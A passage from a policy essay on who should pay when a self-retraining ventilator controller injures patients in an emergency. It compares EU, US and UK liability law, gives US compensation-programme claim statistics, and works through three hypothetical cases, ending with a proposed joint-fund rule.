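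Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, because changes planned for in the first assessment don't trigger the rule. A provider can take on more work by describing many possible changes in that assessment, or describe few and leave the work to whoever needs to make other changes. Before buying a controller, a hospital should find out which changes the assessment covers.

It can also be hard to tell whether an operator has modified a system. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses vendor-provided settings to change how a recruitment system ranks applicants. This leaves the code and training data unchanged but might change the risks. It would be similarly unclear whether a hospital engineer who raises a pressure limit through a service menu has modified the system.

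Another of Schnurr's examples involves four AI systems from different vendors in one hospital. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. If the risk model's vendor recalibrates it within an approved plan, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody changed the alarm system. There may have been no substantial modification to either system. If a patient is injured and both products turn out to be defective, the Product Liability Directive lets the patient claim the full amount from either manufacturer and leaves the two companies to divide the cost between them.

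### Immunity and a public fund in the United States

US law takes almost the opposite approach in a health emergency. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary declare that certain drugs, vaccines and devices are countermeasures against a threat. People injured by a countermeasure then generally can't sue the companies that made or distributed it, or the officials and health workers who organised its use or gave it to patients. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which is very hard to prove.

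The immunity can cover devices that companies have modified to treat an epidemic, as long as the FDA has cleared them, authorised them for emergency use or allowed them in a trial. A ventilator retrained under an approved plan would therefore probably qualify if the secretary's declaration included ventilators. One retrained outside the plan might not, because it might no longer count as the device the FDA cleared.

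Injured people who lose the right to sue can instead apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, run by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives the program's results up to 1 June 2026.

| Claims since the programme began | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 |
| Still waiting for a decision | 6,756 |
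| Decided | 8,004 |
| Denied because medical records were missing | 3,081 |
| Denied because the claim came too late | 2,673 |
| Denied for lack of proof or of a covered injury | 1,682 |
| Denied because the product was not covered or not named | 419 |
| Found eligible | 149 |
| Paid | 90 |

The programme found fewer than 2% of decided claims eligible, and had paid about one in 164 of all claims filed. Anyone can file a claim, and many of the injuries may have had other causes, so the low figure doesn't prove that the programme rejects most valid claims. But 73% of denials were for missing records or missed deadlines, so the programme denied those claims without deciding what had caused the injury. Among claims it either found eligible or denied for lack of proof or of a covered injury, 8% were eligible.

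The programme now decides claims faster, but it hasn't found a larger share of them eligible. By June 2024 it had decided only 3,483 claims and found 92 eligible, according to GAO's *COVID-19*, a report from the office that audits federal spending for Congress. Over the next two years it decided about 4,500 more and found 57 of them eligible, or 1.3%. A table from HRSA (2025) lists some very small payments, such as $182.20 for a shoulder injury and $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The programme covers only costs that insurance and other sources don't, which may explain why these payments are so small.

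The rules of the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program would be particularly hard on ventilator patients. They have one year to file, and a patient who spent weeks under sedation may not learn for months that a changed model was in use. Unless the injury is on an official list, HRSA requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the countermeasure directly caused it. Such evidence would be difficult to provide for someone whose lungs were already failing. Courts cannot review HRSA's decision.

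The United States has a programme for routine vaccines, separate from the emergency one and financed by a tax on each dose. According to HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026), people can receive compensation if the health department concedes the claim, a court decides in their favour, or the case is settled. The emergency programme's weaknesses therefore come more from its deadlines, standard of proof and lack of review than from its being a public fund.

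### Naming a company before anything goes wrong

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each type of self-driving car needs government authorisation before it reaches the road, and every authorisation names one company as responsible for the car. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. It must show that it is reputable and has enough money, and it must make sure that the car continues to drive safely and legally, including after software updates.

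The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. That person must still insure the car and take over within a set time when it signals a handover. The Act protects the person most likely to become a moral crumple zone, though the protection weakens at the handover, where the Air France pilots failed. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to hide safety information from the regulator, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured.

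An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. The car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the cost from whoever was liable. The insurer can refuse to compensate a policyholder who made forbidden changes to the software or skipped an update they should have known was critical to safety.

The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence of how well it works. It may also be easier to apply to cars than to ventilators, because a pedestrian hit by a car was usually healthy beforehand. But a hospital group can copy the Act's central idea by requiring the provider to sign the permission as the company responsible for every version made within the limits. If the provider refuses, the hospitals learn before an outbreak that it does not trust its own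 retraining.

### Four ways to divide the cost

The provider can pay for injuries, the operator can pay, or both can pay according to who controlled the change. Alternatively, a public fund can pay while everyone else is immune from liability. The choice affects how carefully the provider and operator behave, as well as what compensation patients receive.

In the invented ventilator example, suppose each unsafe setting leads to an average of €1,000 in compensation. Better testing, mainly by the provider, could halve the chance of a bad change from 10% to 5%. Without reversal, that would prevent about 42 unsafe settings a week and save €42,000 in compensation. Quick reversal, which only the hospitals can do, would instead prevent 54 a week and save €54,000.

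| Who bears the cost | Does the provider save money by testing better? | Do the hospitals save money by reversing quickly? | What an injured patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | No | Full losses, if the patient can show a defect |
| Operator | No | Yes | Full losses, but in many countries only if the hospital was careless |
| Both, by control over the change | Yes | Yes | Full losses, but possibly after a long dispute over who controlled what |
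| Public fund, with immunity for everyone else | No | No | Whatever the fund's rules allow |

The table is based on reasoning about incentives, not measured results, and money isn't the only incentive. Clinicians also care about their patients, and a regulator can take a dangerous product off the market. Still, the table counts against general immunity, which gives both sides less reason to be careful. Supporters of immunity reply that without it, companies might withhold a product that could save thousands of lives. That argument is stronger for a new vaccine than for a controller that the hospitals already own.

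If the provider had to pay for everything the controller does, it would save money by disabling self-modification and telling hospitals to switch the controller off, even though more patients would be injured. With the controller off, clinicians make 250 unsafe settings a week, and the provider pays for none of them. If the controller changes itself and the hospitals can reverse a bad change, the expected number falls to 181, but the provider pays for all of them.

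Dividing the cost by control gives both sides the right incentives, but a patient shouldn't have to wait while they argue. British car insurance and the EU's rule on multiple manufacturers suggest a way around this, in which one party pays the patient in full and the others settle up afterwards. For the hypothetical ten hospitals, the rule might read:

1. A joint fund pays every patient injured by a ventilator setting during a declared emergency, whether the unchanged controller, a changed version or a clinician made the setting. Patients don't have to prove fault, and they keep their right to sue.
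2. The provider and the hospital group each pay half of the cost, whether or not a change goes ahead.
3. If either of them breaks the change limits, the test rules or the withdrawal rule, it pays the whole cost of the injuries that result.
4. An approver who read the page and judged the sample cases pays nothing personally. The hospital answers for the approver's honest mistakes.
5. Both sides give investigators their records within seven days, including records of changes that they refused.

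The fund must also cover clinicians' settings. Otherwise the hospitals would bear the full cost of 250 unsafe settings with clinicians in charge, but only half the cost of the 400 made by the unchanged controller, so they would save money by choosing the more dangerous option. With equal shares, however, each side keeps only half the benefit of its own care, so the provider would save €21,000 a week from better testing instead of €42,000. The provider would probably also raise its price to cover its share of the clinicians' mistakes.

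### A bad change within the limits

In the first hypothetical case, a retrained version passes its test, a physician approves it, and one hospital starts using it. The test cases came mostly from younger patients, and the version sets pressures too high for older ones. Staff withdraw it after it has made 34 settings, seven of them unsafe, and one patient has a lasting lung injury.

The provider has to explain why the test missed the problem, and the hospital has to explain its choice of cases. Under EU law the provider would probably have to pay, because it authorised this kind of retraining. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but a test that included more older patients might well have revealed it. In the United States, if a PREP Act declaration covered the ventilator, the patient would probably have to apply to the compensation programme. Under the draft rule,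 the joint fund pays at once and the two sides share the cost.

The approver shouldn't take the blame unless the page showed the patients' ages. If it did, both the approver and the engineers who chose the page's layout missed a warning. If everyone followed reasonable rules, the injury is part of the risk the ministry accepted when it granted the permission, and the ministry should defend that decision publicly.

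### A change outside the limits

In the second case, the controller stays within its limits, but patients with the new disease seem to need more air pressure than the fixed bound of 30 allows. At three in the morning, a hospital engineer uses a service menu to raise the bound to 36. Several patients improve, but one suffers a collapsed lung.

The hospital must explain this change, because the provider never authorised it. If a court considers it a substantial modification, the hospital counts as the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive and owes the patient compensation. From August 2028 it could also become the provider under the AI Act. If the original provider left a safety bound in an unlocked menu, a court might find that the product was already defective, and the patient could then claim from both the hospital and the original provider. In the United States, the altered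 device might have lost its immunity.

Blame depends on what else the engineer could have done. The change limits were meant to leave clinicians to set the higher pressure by hand for each patient who needed it, but the engineer's change affected everyone connected to the controller. That is hard to excuse if enough clinicians were on duty. If only one clinician was available for 30 patients, the engineer may have saved more lives than the change endangered, and much of the blame would belong to whoever left the hospital so short of staff.

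If no person raised the bound and the controller exceeded it because the provider's enforcement software failed, the fault is in the product, and the provider should pay for the harm and explain the failure.

### A refusal to adapt

In the third case, the emergency trigger is met and the hospitals are short of clinicians, but the medical director decides that letting the controller modify itself is too risky. The unchanged controller keeps running and makes 400 unsafe settings in a week. The expected number was 181 if it had been allowed to change and the hospitals had reversed any bad change. Some patients die who would probably have lived if the director had allowed the change.

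The law is less strict about such refusals. Under the Product Liability Directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, and the recitals make clear that providers have no general duty to supply updates. But a controller may itself be defective once it is known that 8% of its settings are unsafe. If the missing update was necessary for safety and within the provider's control, the provider can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after sale. It might argue instead that the law stopped it from installing an unapproved version, but that defence is weak if it never warned the hospitals or applied for a plan that would have allowed the change.

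Proving that the refusal caused a particular injury would be difficult, because the outcome would depend on a probability that nobody can estimate precisely enough. On these figures, self-modification would have prevented 55% of the unsafe settings, so a patient could barely show that it would more likely than not have helped. But if the chance of a bad change had been 20% instead of 10%, the expected number of unsafe settings after a change would have been 212. Self-modification would then have prevented only 47%, and every claim would fail under a more-likely-than-not standard.

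Decision-makers have a reason to be too cautious, because a patient injured by a new version can identify the version and the physician who signed for it, while a patient who might have benefited from a change that was never made may not know there was a choice. The draft rule reduces this bias, because the joint fund pays both kinds of patient, and the hospital group bears the same share either way. The director should also have to record the reasons for refusing a change, as an approver does for allowing one.

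The director deserves blame only if the decision was unreasonable at the time. The director would be right to refuse a version that had failed its test, even if that version later turned out to be good, but wrong to refuse to look at the results because signing might lead to a lawsuit.
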